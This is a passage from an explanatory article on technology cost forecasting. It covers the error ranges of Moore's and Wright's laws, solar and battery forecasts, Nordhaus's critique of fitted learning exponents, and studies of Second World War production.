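where y is performance, t is time, and α, β and λ are constants. The constant λ controls the shape. As λ approaches zero the curve becomes an ordinary exponential. With a positive λ performance grows more slowly than that, and with a negative λ it grows faster. The doubling time changes by 0.693 × λ years every year. If λ is −0.1 and performance currently doubles every five years, for example, the doubling time shrinks by about 0.07 years each year. It reaches zero after 72 years, when the curve becomes infinite.

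The fitted λ was negative and statistically significant for all six measures, so the researchers rejected a constant exponential rate. They also tried two exponentials joined at a break, and a "double exponential" proposed by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially but never becomes infinite. They compared the curves using a score that penalizes extra parameters. The joined exponentials scored better than the curve above on five of the six measures, and the double exponential scored worse on four, but the differences were too small to rank the curves. All the curves lie close together over the historical period but spread far apart when extended a few decades. Unlike in the 2013 test, the researchers judged each curve only on the data used to fit it, and they warned that such fits are unreliable for prediction.

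If progress speeds up over the long run, Moore's law with a fixed rate will predict too little improvement. Farmer and Lafond suggest that a fixed rate may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less. Nagy and colleagues went further in their 2013 paper and suggested that Moore's law might do much worse than Wright's law over longer periods. That would follow if experience had accelerated along with performance, but the 2011 study had no data on output.

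Later figures also give no reason to assume the acceleration will continue. Blok's *Trends in Computing (2011)* tracked the prices of computer components and was updated until 2021, by which time the trends had slowed dramatically.

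## Error ranges for both rules, and how forecasts have fared since 2013

The 2013 test measured how far forecasts missed on average. It included an adjustment for each product, which the researchers could estimate only after seeing the errors in that product's forecasts. But a forecaster needs to know in advance how wrong a particular forecast may be. Farmer and Lafond worked out an error range for Moore's law forecasts, and Lafond and colleagues then did the same for Wright's law.

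### Moore's law as a random walk

The straight-line fits of the 2013 test treated every departure from the trend as temporary. Farmer and Lafond assumed instead that departures last. In their version, the logarithm of cost changes every year by a fixed amount, called the drift, plus a random shock:

log C(t) = log C(t − 1) − m + shock

Here m is the rate of cost decline, and the shocks vary around zero with a standard deviation of K. Each year's change starts from the previous year's cost, so a shock shifts the cost in all later years. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. The forecast starts at the latest cost and falls at the average past rate. That average depends only on the first and last costs in the record, because the yearly changes between them add up to the total change.

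The forecast can go wrong because new shocks will arrive and because the past average is only an estimate of the true drift. Farmer and Lafond combined both sources of error in one formula:

variance of the error = K² × (T + T²/n)

T is the number of years ahead, and n is the number of yearly changes in the record, which is one fewer than the number of years of data. The error is in natural logarithms, so an error of 0.69 means the forecast is off by a factor of two.

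The T in the bracket comes from future shocks, which are independent, so their variances add up, one K² for each year. The T²/n comes from error in the estimated drift. An average of n yearly changes has a variance of K²/n, and the same error is added in every year of the forecast, so after T years the error is T times as large and its variance T² times as large. Future shocks contribute more to the total variance until T equals n, when the forecast covers as many years as the record. After that, the uncertain drift contributes more.

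A longer record therefore makes the error range of a long forecast much smaller. With six years of data, n is 5 and the bracket for a twenty-year forecast is 20 + 80 = 100, so the standard deviation is 10K. With 34 years of data, the bracket is 20 + 12 = 32 and the standard deviation is 5.7K.

### A forecast for solar panels in 2030

Farmer and Lafond applied the method to solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. Their data covered 33 yearly cost changes, with an average decline of 0.10 and a K of 0.15.

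For 2030, T is 17. The middle forecast is 0.82 × e^(−1.7), or about $0.15 per watt. The bracketed term is 17 + 289/33 = 25.8, so the variance is 0.0225 × 25.8 = 0.58 and the standard deviation is 0.76. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations each way, a factor of about 4.4, so it runs from $0.03 to $0.67. The chance that the price will be no lower than in 2013 is just over 1%.

Farmer and Lafond put that chance at about 5%, because they found that the simple formula's ranges are too narrow. They had tested it by hindcasting on 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts up to twenty years ahead, each from only six years of data. They divided each error by the technology's own estimate of K and by the square root of T + T²/n. If the theory is right, these scaled errors should follow the same distribution for every technology and horizon. The errors grew with the horizon as predicted, but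 the squared errors were about twice as large as they should have been.

The researchers explained the excess by letting part of each shock carry over into the next year's change. This is plausible, partly because many of the records are yearly averages, and averaging a random walk creates such carry-over. A carry-over of 63% fitted the errors well at all horizons. Each shock then eventually moves the cost by 1.63 times its initial size, which nearly doubles the variance of a long forecast. The table applies both versions to solar panels, in 2013 dollars per watt.

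| Year | Years ahead (T) | T²/n | Middle forecast | 95% range, simple formula | 95% range, with carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1 | 0.03 | $0.74 | $0.55 to $1.00 | $0.55 to $1.00 |
| 2018 | 5 | 0.8 | $0.50 | $0.25 to $1.01 | $0.20 to $1.25 |
| 2023 | 10 | 3.0 | $0.30 | $0.10 to $0.87 | $0.07 to $1.26 |
| 2030 | 17 | 8.8 | $0.15 | $0.03 to $0.67 | $0.02 to $1.13 |

The same calculation can compare two technologies. Farmer and Lafond imagined a rival to solar panels that cost a third as much in 2013 and whose cost had no trend. The middle forecasts for the two cross in 2024, when each has an even chance of being cheaper. The rival's volatility affects how quickly the odds shift before and after that date, but not the date itself.

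One weakness is that the researchers chose the carry-over, 0.63, by fitting the formula to the forecast errors it was meant to explain. Estimates from the records of individual technologies averaged only 0.25, and a statistical test rejected that value because it still predicted errors that were too small. Fitting a single number to more than 6,000 errors leaves little room for overfitting, but that number may also be compensating for other faults in the model. Farmer and Lafond said that records this short could not show whether the model was correctly specified.

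Two other results support the use of long-run trends. Forecasts improved steadily as the researchers used more years of past data, up to 17, as one would expect if each technology's drift stays roughly constant. The forecasts also showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, costs tended to fall slightly less than forecast, but few records were long enough to test this.

### Why Wright's law has almost the same error range

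Lafond and colleagues treated Wright's law in the same way. Each year, the logarithm of cost falls by w times the growth of log experience, plus or minus a random shock with standard deviation σ. To make a forecast, one estimates w from the record and applies it to the growth of experience over the coming years, which the researchers took as known. The formula is

variance of the error = σ² × (T + F²/S)

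F is the total growth of log experience over the forecast period, and S is the sum of the squares of its yearly growth in the past record. Future shocks again contribute T. The other term comes from uncertainty in the exponent, whose estimate has a variance of σ²/S. Any error in that estimate is multiplied by F.

If experience always grows at the same rate g, then F is gT and S is ng². The growth rate cancels out of F²/S, leaving T²/n, and the formula becomes the one for Moore's law. A forecaster then needs only wg, the yearly rate of cost decline. Estimating w and multiplying it by a known g is the same as estimating that rate directly.

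If the growth of experience fluctuates around g with a standard deviation of s, then S is approximately n(g² + s²). As long as the average growth rate stays the same in the future, the second term becomes

(T²/n) × g²/(g² + s²)

This is smaller than T²/n, so Wright's law has an advantage. In years when experience grows a lot, costs should fall enough to stand out from the random shocks, which makes the exponent easier to estimate.

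The gain is usually small. With the growth figures from Lafond and colleagues, the second term shrinks by 4% for transistors, 15% for solar panels, 47% for wind turbines and 64% for primary magnesium. The term for future shocks does not shrink. In a twenty-year forecast for solar panels, the bracket falls from 30 to 28.5, so the typical error falls by about 2.5%. Even for magnesium, where output was extremely erratic, the typical error falls by only about 12%.

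These figures assume that Wright's law is true and that the yearly shocks are equally large under both rules. If fluctuations in experience affect costs, accounting for them should leave less unexplained noise. It does for titanium sponge, where the standard deviation of the shocks is 0.075 under Wright's law and 0.099 under Moore's. The difference is smaller for transistors (0.226 against 0.240), and Wright's law leaves more noise for hard disk drives (0.364 against 0.314).

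By this formula, a forecast of what would happen if production sped up is less certain than one that assumes past growth will continue, even if Wright's law holds exactly. If the growth rate of experience doubles, F doubles and the second term becomes four times as large. For a ten-year forecast from 40 yearly changes, the bracket rises from 12.5 to 20, and the typical error grows by about a quarter.

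### Why experience grows so smoothly

The growth of experience has only about tanh(g/2) times the variance of the growth of output. If the two varied equally, Wright's law would have a larger advantage. Lafond and colleagues derived the factor tanh(g/2) with an approximation that holds for small fluctuations after a long time, and a shorter argument gives the same result.

When output grows at a trend rate g, the growth of experience in any year is roughly a weighted average of output growth in that year and all earlier ones. At g = 0.10, the current year has a weight of 9.5%, the year before 8.6%, and each earlier year e^(−0.10) times the weight of the next. Independent ups and downs therefore largely cancel out. The variance of such an average is the variance of output growth times the sum of the squared weights:

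(1 − e^(−g))² / (1 − e^(−2g)) = (1 − e^(−g)) / (1 + e^(−g)) = tanh(g/2)

This is 0.05 at g = 0.10 and 0.29 at g = 0.60, a rate typical of computer chips. Smoothing is weaker in fast-growing industries because recent years make up more of the total.

The formula works fairly well on the real data. For DRAM memory chips, it predicts a standard deviation of 0.139 for the growth of experience, and the measured value is 0.133. For primary aluminum, it predicts 0.054, and the measured value is 0.040. The growth of experience with solar panels fluctuated more than predicted, with a standard deviation of 0.133 instead of 0.080. This could happen if good and bad years for panel production came in runs, because fluctuations that last several years don't cancel out as easily.

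Lafond and colleagues compared the two rules' hindcasts for their 51 products, again using six years of data at a time, and found that the errors were usually similar in size and direction. Wright's law did slightly better, mainly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts. Its hindcasts also used the actual figures for later experience, which gave it an advantage.

The errors of Wright's law were about as large as the theory predicts, once Lafond and colleagues allowed for a carry-over of 19%. This supports the error ranges more than the law itself, because the researchers checked that the errors were compatible with a true experience curve, but did not check whether a spurious one would have produced similar errors.

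### Solar forecasts and later prices

In their 2013 paper, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from residential solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The range widens from a factor of about two on either side of the forecast to a factor of about five.

A rough calculation suggests that the 2020 forecast was good. Farmer and Lafond cite an International Energy Agency estimate that solar electricity cost 17.7 cents per kilowatt-hour worldwide in 2013. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports that the investment cost of solar systems fell by 15% a year from 2010 to 2020. If the cost of electricity fell at that rate after 2013, it was 5.7 cents in 2020. This is a worldwide figure, however, and electricity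 usually costs more from panels on houses than from large solar plants.

Panel prices allow a more direct check. Farmer and Lafond's method gives a middle forecast of $0.45 per watt for 2019, with a 95% range of $0.16 to $1.27. Our World in Data puts the 2019 price at $0.38, or slightly less after adjusting for inflation since 2013. That is below the middle forecast but well within the range. The range is so wide that a price of $1 would also have fallen within it, so this one result is weak evidence about whether the range is right.

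Lafond and colleagues also forecast panel prices up to 2025. They assumed that experience would keep growing at its past rate, so both rules implied that prices would fall by about 11% a year, to about a third of the starting price after nine years. The 95% range at that point is a factor of three on either side, from a ninth of the starting price to no change.

Way and colleagues tested this version of Wright's law on solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolyzers, which use electricity to make hydrogen. For each of a series of past years, they fitted the law to the data available at the time, then forecast later costs using the deployment that actually followed. For solar, wind and batteries, most of the actual costs were within the forecasts' 95% ranges. The electrolyzer forecasts were less accurate, and their ranges were much wider because the record was short and volatile.

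Large models of energy and the economy did much worse on solar power. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections from nine modeling teams of how fast the investment cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year, and all were below 6%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year, which adds up to an 80% drop over the decade, compared with 23% under the average projection. A 2010 forecast that used Wright's law alone came much closer than any projection these teams or the IEA made at the time.

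Many of these models also include Wright's law, usually with limits on how fast a technology can spread and a floor below which its cost cannot fall. Without such limits, a model that chooses the cheapest technologies may build solar plants impossibly fast, because each plant makes the next one cheaper. But solar costs have repeatedly fallen below the assumed floors, and Way and colleagues know of no empirical evidence for such floors. They conclude that excessively strict limits are probably an important reason for the errors.

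The comparison gives Wright's law an advantage because Way and colleagues used the true deployment figures in their hindcasts, while the other modelers had to forecast deployment and expected too little. Underestimating deployment can by itself explain much of a missed cost decline. With an exponent of 0.38, costs fall by about 13% a year if experience grows by 44% a year, the average growth rate of solar energy over the previous thirty years. If experience grows by only 16% a year, costs fall by 5.5%. Published cost projections were still often too high in 2025, especially for solar power and batteries, according to *Clean technology cost projections*.

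Cost floors may still matter for other technologies. Baumgärtner (2025), in *Dynamic models for clean energy technology diffusion and improvement*, broke the cost of electricity into its components and concluded that solar costs will probably fall further but that wind power may soon reach its lowest possible cost. The thesis also examined models that predict when the growth of solar and wind power will level off, and found that many of their results were not robust. Deployment of both had not clearly departed from exponential growth, so the two rules had not yet been tested in a slowdown, when their forecasts would differ.

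Wide ranges can still be useful for decisions. Way and colleagues estimated that solar electricity would cost between about $2 and $40 per megawatt-hour in 2050 if the world replaces fossil fuels quickly. They simulated many possible paths for all the main energy technologies and found a roughly 80% chance that a fast transition would cost less in total than keeping the present system. They reached similar conclusions using Moore's law instead of Wright's.

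### The two rules against expert judgment

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021), Meng, Way and colleagues compared experts' cost forecasts for six energy technologies with forecasts from four statistical methods, which used either Wright's law or Moore's law. They made the statistical forecasts from the data available in various past years, then checked both kinds against actual costs in 2019. All the forecasts were for ten years ahead or less.

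The statistical methods' ranges, which ran from the 5th to the 95th percentile, contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* reports that the middle statistical forecast was also closer to the actual cost than the experts' was for five of the six technologies. The experts scored poorly partly because they were overconfident. In forecasts for 2030, covering ten technologies, they again generally gave narrower ranges than the statistical methods.

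But both approaches underestimated progress. For five of the six technologies, the middle forecasts were higher than actual 2019 costs. Meng and colleagues think policies, markets and social pressure changed the whole energy sector in a way that neither past data nor the experts had captured.

For a single technology, a miss of this kind is within the expected range. If solar costs had fallen by 10% a year from 2010 to 2020, close to their long-term trend, they would have ended at 35% of their starting level. They actually fell by 15% a year and ended at 20%, which is 44% lower than that. The 95% range for a ten-year solar forecast allows a factor of about four. The more serious problem is that five of the six technologies deviated in the same direction. Forecasters who treat each technology's shocks as independent will underestimate the chance that many forecasts fail together, which matters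 when they add up the cost of a whole energy system.

It also makes the comparison weaker evidence than six technologies would normally provide, since the same decade of climate policy affected all six. The researchers warn against concluding that statistical methods are better in most cases. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts covered many industries and earlier decades, and their long forecasts tended to err the other way, so the faster progress of the 2010s may not be a general pattern.

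### Batteries, new technologies and rockets

Battery prices have moved even further from what experts expected. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* (2025) cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts related to electric trucks. The curve that best fits those forecasts shows battery packs reaching about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. The actual price reached that level in 2024, 26 years early.

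The same paper fits an experience curve to batteries, with a learning rate of 28%, and finds that production has grown by 60% a year. It combines the two trends to forecast a price of $27 in 2050. That forecast requires growth to slow sharply. A fall from $100 to $27 takes four doublings of experience, which at 60% a year would take about six years, so the price would reach $27 by about 2030. If both trends continued until 2050, the price would be well under a dollar. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on an assumption about future production, and the experience curve's close fit to past prices is no evidence for that assumption.

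Technologies with little production history need a different approach. For *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026), Sievert and colleagues asked experts in 2024 how complex a technology's components were and how much each project had to be customized, but not about costs. They then gave each component a range of learning rates observed in similar technologies. When they tested this method on solar, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. Experts may therefore know useful things about a technology even when they are poor at predicting its price.

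Even with a good estimate of the learning rate, forecasters must decide which experience counts and which parts of the cost it lowers. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) shows for electrolyzers that reasonable models can therefore give very different costs with the same learning rate. At a learning rate of 20% per doubling of experience, five doublings cut a system's cost to 33% of the original if every part gets cheaper, but only to 66% if half the original cost is construction work that never does. The forecast also depends on whether producers of one design learn from other designs or only from their own. The error formulas of Lafond and colleagues leave out this uncertainty because they take the form of the curve as given.

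More complicated statistical methods have not clearly solved these problems. In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) reviewed 25 studies that extrapolated technological trends, some with machine learning. They concluded that more evidence is needed to show whether hybrid methods that include machine learning are better than traditional ones.

Space launch will provide another test in 2030. Terzi and Nicoli forecast that the average cost of sending a kilogram to orbit will fall from about $3,800 to $1,600 by the end of the decade and to $300 in 2040, if payload keeps growing by 13.3% a year as it has since 2010. Their learning rate for the whole period since 1960 is 21%, which would lower costs by only about 4% a year, to roughly $3,100 in 2030, if cumulative payload grew at about 13.3% a year. The forecast therefore implies a much higher learning rate,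 and they do find signs that around 2010 costs began to fall faster with each doubling of cumulative payload.

If only the years since 2010 are relevant, there are only 15 yearly changes to use. For a forecast 15 years ahead, the bracket in the error formula is then 15 + 15 = 30, compared with 18.5 using all 65 changes since 1960. This makes the typical error for 2040 about 27% larger, even if the yearly shocks are no bigger than before and payload grows exactly as expected.

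## Separating experience from the passage of time, 2009 to 2022

A government that subsidizes a young technology to make it cheaper is assuming that experience causes costs to fall, rather than just growing as they fall. Most industry records can't be used to test this, because experience usually grows so smoothly that its effect is hard to separate from that of time. In a paper first released in 2009 and published in a journal in 2014, Nordhaus argued that the learning exponents fitted to such records are generally too high. The broadest attempt to measure the error used American production in the Second World War, when output rose and fell with military needs.

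### How a time trend inflates the exponent

Nordhaus assumed that costs fall for two reasons. Experience lowers them with a true exponent b, and everything else lowers them at a steady yearly rate h, the exogenous trend. If experience grows at the rate g, the rate of cost decline is

m = h + bg

Nordhaus then brought in the buyers. Prices fall as fast as costs, and lower prices raise sales. The elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Sales would also grow at a rate z if prices stayed the same, because population and incomes grow. Output therefore grows at the rate

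g = εm + z

When growth is steady, experience grows as fast as output, so g is the same in both equations. Putting the second equation into the first gives m = h + b(εm + z), and collecting the terms in m gives

m = (h + bz) / (1 − εb)

Putting the first into the second gives

g = (εh + z) / (1 − εb)

An analyst who fits Wright's law to this industry will find an exponent of m/g. The denominators cancel, leaving

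w = (h + bz) / (εh + z)

To recover the true exponent b from the fitted exponent w, the analyst would need reliable figures for the exogenous trend, the elasticity and the outside growth of demand.

Nordhaus's example of a typical industry has an elasticity of 1, outside demand growth of 0.04 a year and an exogenous trend of 0.01 a year. If experience has no effect on costs, b is 0 and the fitted exponent is 0.01/(0.04 + 0.01) = 0.2, so an analyst would wrongly report that costs fall by 13% with each doubling of experience. If b is 0.25, the numerator rises to 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.02 and the fitted exponent is 0.4. The analyst would then report a learning rate of 24%, when the true rate is 16%.

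Dividing the first equation by g gives the same result in a simpler form:

w = b + h/g

The error in the fitted exponent is the exogenous trend divided by the growth rate of experience, so the exponent is correct only if there is no exogenous trend. In the first example, experience grows at 0.05 and the error is 0.2. In the second, experience grows at 0.067 because learning makes the product cheaper and buyers purchase more, so the error is 0.15.

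Elastic demand does not cause the error in this model. It makes experience grow faster, which reduces h/g. If buyers ignored the price, the fitted exponent in the first example would be 0.25 instead of 0.2.

Buyers' response to lower prices misleads analysts more when growth is uneven. If a cheaper raw material cuts a product's cost, buyers order more, so experience grows unusually fast at about the time that costs fall. An analyst who compares fast years with slow ones will find that costs fell more when experience grew faster, but this is reverse causation, because the lower cost caused the extra experience. In their study of war production, Lafond and colleagues cite a 2012 simulation by Peter Thompson in which costs depended only on time and lasting random shocks. When demand was elastic, the standard fit still showed an effect of experience. Analysts need uneven growth to separate the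 effect of experience from that of time, but uneven growth also makes ordinary market data less trustworthy.

Nordhaus's exogenous trend includes inventions made elsewhere, returns to research, and economies of scale. The last two can depend on how much of the product a company sells, so larger orders could speed up part of a trend that the model treats as independent of output, even if nobody learned from past production.

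### Tests on American productivity and 34 industries

When Nordhaus included time in the formula, he got an exponent of 2.15 for American business productivity, which makes no economic sense. It implies that experience alone would have raised productivity by about 8% a year from 1948 to 2007, when productivity actually rose by about 1% a year. The time trend would have to have lowered it by about 7% a year.

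For a second test, Nordhaus took 34 industry groups with well-measured output and prices, including farms, trucking, retail trade and computers. The data began in 1947 or 1959 and ended in 2007. To measure progress, Nordhaus compared each industry's prices with its hourly earnings. For instance, if hourly earnings rise by 3% in a year and prices by 1%, the industry's real cost has fallen by about 2%.

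When experience was the only explanatory variable, the fitted exponents ran from −0.15 to 10.1. The average was 2.10, which would mean that costs fall by 77% with each doubling of experience, and the median was 1.16, which would mean a fall of 55%. Only four of the 34 exponents were between 0 and 0.5, the range that Nordhaus considered plausible. When the formula also included a time trend, the correlation between the new exponents and the old ones was only 0.009.

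Nordhaus defended using industries as broad as retail trade to test a rule about airplanes. He argued that an industry's exponent is an average of the exponents of its parts if each part grows steadily and the parts that learn fastest don't grow at systematically different rates. Lafond and colleagues point out that output in many of these industries grew almost exponentially, which makes any fit with both experience and time unstable. This explains the missing correlation, but not the high exponents in the fits without a time trend. Nordhaus's model predicts such exponents for mature industries, where experience grows slowly and h/g is large.

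### Why milk has an exponent of 2.6

The table shows how strongly the error depends on growth. In every row, the true exponent is 0.2 (a 13% learning rate) and the exogenous trend lowers costs by about 2% a year.

| Growth rate of experience (g) | Fitted exponent (w) | Apparent learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.20 | 78% |
| 0.03 | 0.87 | 45% |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 24% |
| 0.30 | 0.27 | 17% |
| 0.60 | 0.23 | 15% |

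The products in the forecasting study by Lafond and colleagues partly fit this pattern. Seven of the 51 have a fitted exponent above 1: cars, milk, isopropyl alcohol, neoprene rubber, phthalic anhydride, titanium dioxide and sodium. In all seven, experience grew at less than 0.06 a year. But slow growth produces a high exponent only if costs fall for other reasons. Experience with carbon black and aluminum also grew slowly, yet their exponents are below 0.3 because their costs fell by about 1.5% a year or less.

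Lafond and colleagues attribute milk's high exponent to their correction for output before the record starts, which makes experience grow slowly. Leaving the correction out would not give a better answer. If milk production had begun in the first year of the 78-year record, cumulative output by the end would have been more than 100 times the first year's output. Performance improved by a factor of between four and five over the same period. Dividing the logarithm of that improvement by the logarithm of the growth in cumulative output gives an exponent of about 0.33, or a learning rate of 20%. The calculation produces this ordinary-looking experience curve only by wrongly assuming that no milk was produced before the record began.

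The correction shows more realistically how slowly experience grew, and Nordhaus's model explains why the resulting exponent does not measure learning. Performance improved by about 2% a year. With experience growing at 0.7% a year, a true exponent of 0.3 would account for only about a tenth of that improvement. Most of the rest could have come from advances such as better breeding and feed, which need not depend on how much milk farmers have already produced.

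Transistors are at the other extreme. Experience with them grew at 0.582 a year, so an exogenous trend of 0.02 would account for only 0.03 of their estimated exponent of 0.849. If the true exponent were 0.3, the trend would have to lower costs by about 28% a year. Either experience with transistors had a large effect, or something other than their production was lowering costs very fast, with research the obvious candidate.

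### Improvement before production

In a 2015 study, Jeffrey Funk and Christopher Magee examined how technologies improve before anyone sells them. Lafond and colleagues cite it as evidence that large improvements can occur while production experience barely accumulates, which would be surprising if that experience were the main source of progress. Funk writes in *What Does Innovation Today Tell Us About the US Economy Tomorrow?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that the study covered 13 science-based technologies and that creating new materials was a key source of their gains. Researchers could develop such materials in a laboratory without a factory.

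This is strong evidence that progress does not require production, but weaker evidence against a role for experience in a wider sense, since laboratories also build on earlier work. An experience curve based on cumulative research effort could in principle cover the years before the first sale.

In the 2016 version of their study of 28 technology areas, Magee and colleagues found that the exponent depends on whether effort is measured in patents, revenue or units produced, while the yearly rate of improvement does not. For example, if a technology's performance improves at 0.30 a year while its production grows at 0.60 and its revenue at 0.15, the exponent is 0.5 for production and 2 for revenue.

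Research can also create a false link between experience and cost in an established industry. In the chemical company that Sinclair and colleagues studied, the clearest experience curves came from process research that production experience had generally not prompted. A subsidy might still lower costs in such an industry, because a credible promise of future orders would make research worthwhile. Costs would then fall because of the expected orders, and past production would matter mainly as a sign of future sales.

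### American war production as a natural experiment

Ideally, a researcher would measure the effect of experience by ordering factories to raise and lower their output for reasons unrelated to cost. The Second World War came close to such an experiment. American defense spending rose almost 30-fold between 1940 and 1942, and Lafond and colleagues used the surge and the later decline to separate the effect of experience from that of time.

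The war reduced reverse causation because the armed forces bought what they needed at the front, even if it was expensive. An official review in 1943 stated that in war "the criterion is not low costs but victory." Price had been among the criteria for placing contracts in 1940, but a revised list of March 1942 left it out and put speed of delivery first.

It also made the effect of experience easier to separate from the passage of time. Ford began producing the M-20 armored car in May 1943, for example, and output peaked at about 400 a month that September. By the spring of 1944 output had dropped sharply, and it never returned to the peak. The labor needed for each vehicle nevertheless kept falling, and on logarithmic scales it followed a nearly straight line against cumulative output. If economies of scale had been the main cause, labor per vehicle should have risen when output fell. The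 M-20 data alone can't rule out a time trend, because cumulative output grew as time passed. To rule one out, the researchers needed many products whose output followed different paths.

They assembled three sets of data:

- **Labor hours.** There are 152 monthly series on the labor needed per unit. Of these, 124 cover aircraft at particular plants, five cover ships, and 23 come from Ford's archives and cover mostly motor vehicles, among them the jeep.
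- **Unit costs.** For 523 military products of all kinds, the researchers had monthly output but only two costs, one from early in the war and one from late. The costs come from a formerly classified handbook that Diana Greenwald found in the US National Archives.
- **Contract prices.** Ten monthly price indices cover branches of the War Department from January 1942 to August 1945. Some are totals of others.

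Experience from before the war had to be accounted for here too, but the usual correction would not work because output had not grown exponentially. For the second and third sets, the researchers instead estimated prewar output as a share of wartime output. American factories had made about 60,000 aircraft before the war and 300,000 during it, a ratio of 0.2. For the P-61 Black Widow, a fighter of which 680 were built during the war, they therefore assumed that its makers started with the experience of building 136. The researchers did not correct the labor series for prewar experience.

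The data still did not fully separate experience from time. The correlation between the two was 0.81 in the labor data, 0.59 for unit costs and 0.86 for contract prices. In an earlier study of the chemical industry, the corresponding correlations were all above 0.9.

### How much was experience and how much was time

The researchers modeled each change in log cost as a constant plus a multiplier times the change in log experience over the same period. The multiplier is the exponent, and the constant is the exogenous trend. The table gives the exponent with and without the trend. Its last column is the trend divided by the average monthly decline in cost.

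| Data | Average cost decline per month | Exponent without a trend | Exponent with a trend | Share due to the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor hours | 6.6% | 0.253 | 0.217 | 33% |
| Unit costs | 0.8% | 0.098 | 0.055 | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.8% | 0.189 | 0.106 | 54% |

In the labor data, for example, experience grew at 0.201 a month, partly because the series start from zero. Multiplying that rate by the exponent of 0.217 gives a decline of 0.044 a month. The time trend accounts for the other 0.022, a third of the total. Lafond and colleagues conclude from all three datasets, in the version published in 2022, that experience and exogenous progress mattered in roughly similar proportions.

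For unit costs and contract prices, leaving out the trend makes the exponent almost 80% too high. For labor hours the error is only about 17%, because experience grew so quickly that h/g was small. Nordhaus predicted errors of this kind, but these are far smaller than those in the 34 industries.

The evidence is strongest for labor hours, where the exponent stays statistically significant with the trend included and hardly changes when Lafond and colleagues let every product have its own trend. In the contract prices, the effect of experience disappears under the same test, though the margin of error is too wide to exclude the original estimate. Those results also depend on only seven series, after the researchers dropped the totals and the Quartermaster Corps, which bought clothing and other common goods and whose prices rose during the war. The unit-cost data cover the widest range of products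 but include only two costs for each, so the results rely on comparisons between products. One way of making the comparison leaves the exponent statistically insignificant once the trend is included.

Different assumptions about prewar experience often raised the trend's share, though no plausible assumption put it above about 70%. Assuming that some experience fades with time also raised it slightly. "Roughly half" is therefore an average over results that range from a third to 60%, each with its own margin of error. The effect of experience on costs also varied widely between products and was small for some.

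The exogenous trend is also hard to interpret. In the labor data, it lowers hours per unit by about 23% a year. Ordinary progress in the rest of the economy could hardly have been that fast. Some of the decline probably came from new factories and machinery that the government and manufacturers paid for because of the war. A trend can therefore be independent of how many M-20s Ford had built but still depend on the total demand for weapons. Lafond and colleagues tested for this by adding total war production to the formula, but found no consistent effect.

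Most wartime factories also made large numbers of a fixed design. This helps the comparison, because one bomber is much like the next. But many modern experience curves cover a series of new designs, so the wartime split between the effects of experience and time may not apply to them.

### Machinery, pressure and practice

Other studies of the same war raise doubts about whether the gains that follow experience come from learning. The best-known case is the Liberty ships, some 2,500 cargo vessels built to a standard design. In 1965 Leonard Rapping attributed the large fall in labor per ship to what workers and shipyards had learned. According to Lafond and colleagues, Thompson collected better data on the yards' equipment in 2001 and found that most of the gain came from more capital, so earlier researchers had greatly overestimated learning by doing. Extra machinery reduces the hours per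 ship but may not reduce the full cost by as much. This is a reason to give the unit-cost and price data more weight than the labor data, even though the cost and price exponents are smaller and less certain.

Mishina reached a more negative conclusion about the B-17 bomber, rejecting experience as the source of the productivity gains. After accounting for the capital of Boeing's Seattle plant, Mishina found that productivity stopped improving when Boeing scaled production down, even though cumulative output kept rising. The M-20 showed the opposite pattern. Lafond and colleagues say the B-17 result does not hold across their data, where current output has almost no effect once the formula includes experience and time.

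Ilzetzki's *Learning by Necessity* (2023) reopened the question using monthly records from 61 aircraft plants, which made 83 models. The records show reverse causation. Production lines that gained more experience had already been more productive in the year before they gained it. The military sent orders to the plants it expected to deliver, so even in wartime a plant's experience was partly a result of its efficiency.

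Ilzetzki avoided this problem by using shifts in military strategy. The armed forces might choose one bomber plant over another because it was efficient, but they chose between bombers and fighters on military grounds. In August 1943, for example, they lost 60 of 376 bombers in a raid on Schweinfurt, beyond the range of fighter escorts, which strengthened the case for escorts. Ilzetzki divided aircraft into six broad types and predicted the demand on each production line from the output of the same type at all other plants. This prediction excludes any orders a line received because of its own efficiency.

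An extra 1% of demand raised output per hour of labor by about a third of a percent within a year. The gain was similar after allowing for the amount of capital and how intensively the plant used it. The figure is close to a typical experience exponent, but it measures the response to a 1% increase in current monthly orders, which is a much smaller change than a 1% increase in cumulative output.

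After the same increase in demand, output per hour rose about 60% more at plants that were already using their capital intensively than at plants with more slack, and productivity from labor and capital combined rose about twice as much. Managers at plants with little slack had the most to gain from changing how they worked. During the war, aircraft makers moved from building planes almost by hand to using production lines with interchangeable parts. They also sent more work to subcontractors and tried to reduce absenteeism. Ilzetzki calls the result "learning by necessity."

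When Ilzetzki included both current output and experience, the effect of experience was short-lived. This conflicts with Lafond and colleagues' finding that experience matters and current output does not. Unlike Lafond and colleagues, Ilzetzki compared plants within each month, which removes any trend they all share, and controlled for the previous six months of output. With those controls, an unexpected rise in output is almost the same as an unexpected rise in experience. Ilzetzki therefore does not reject learning by doing, and notes that the result could also mean plants learned from production but forgot quickly.

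Both studies support the view that higher demand lowered costs, which is the main point for a government considering a subsidy. They don't establish whether the gains last. Gains from accumulated knowledge should survive a fall in orders, but if the gains come from pressure on a busy plant, progress may stop when the pressure does, as it apparently did at Boeing's Seattle plant. Ilzetzki's estimates become too imprecise after about a year to show which explanation is right.

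### What faster production can buy

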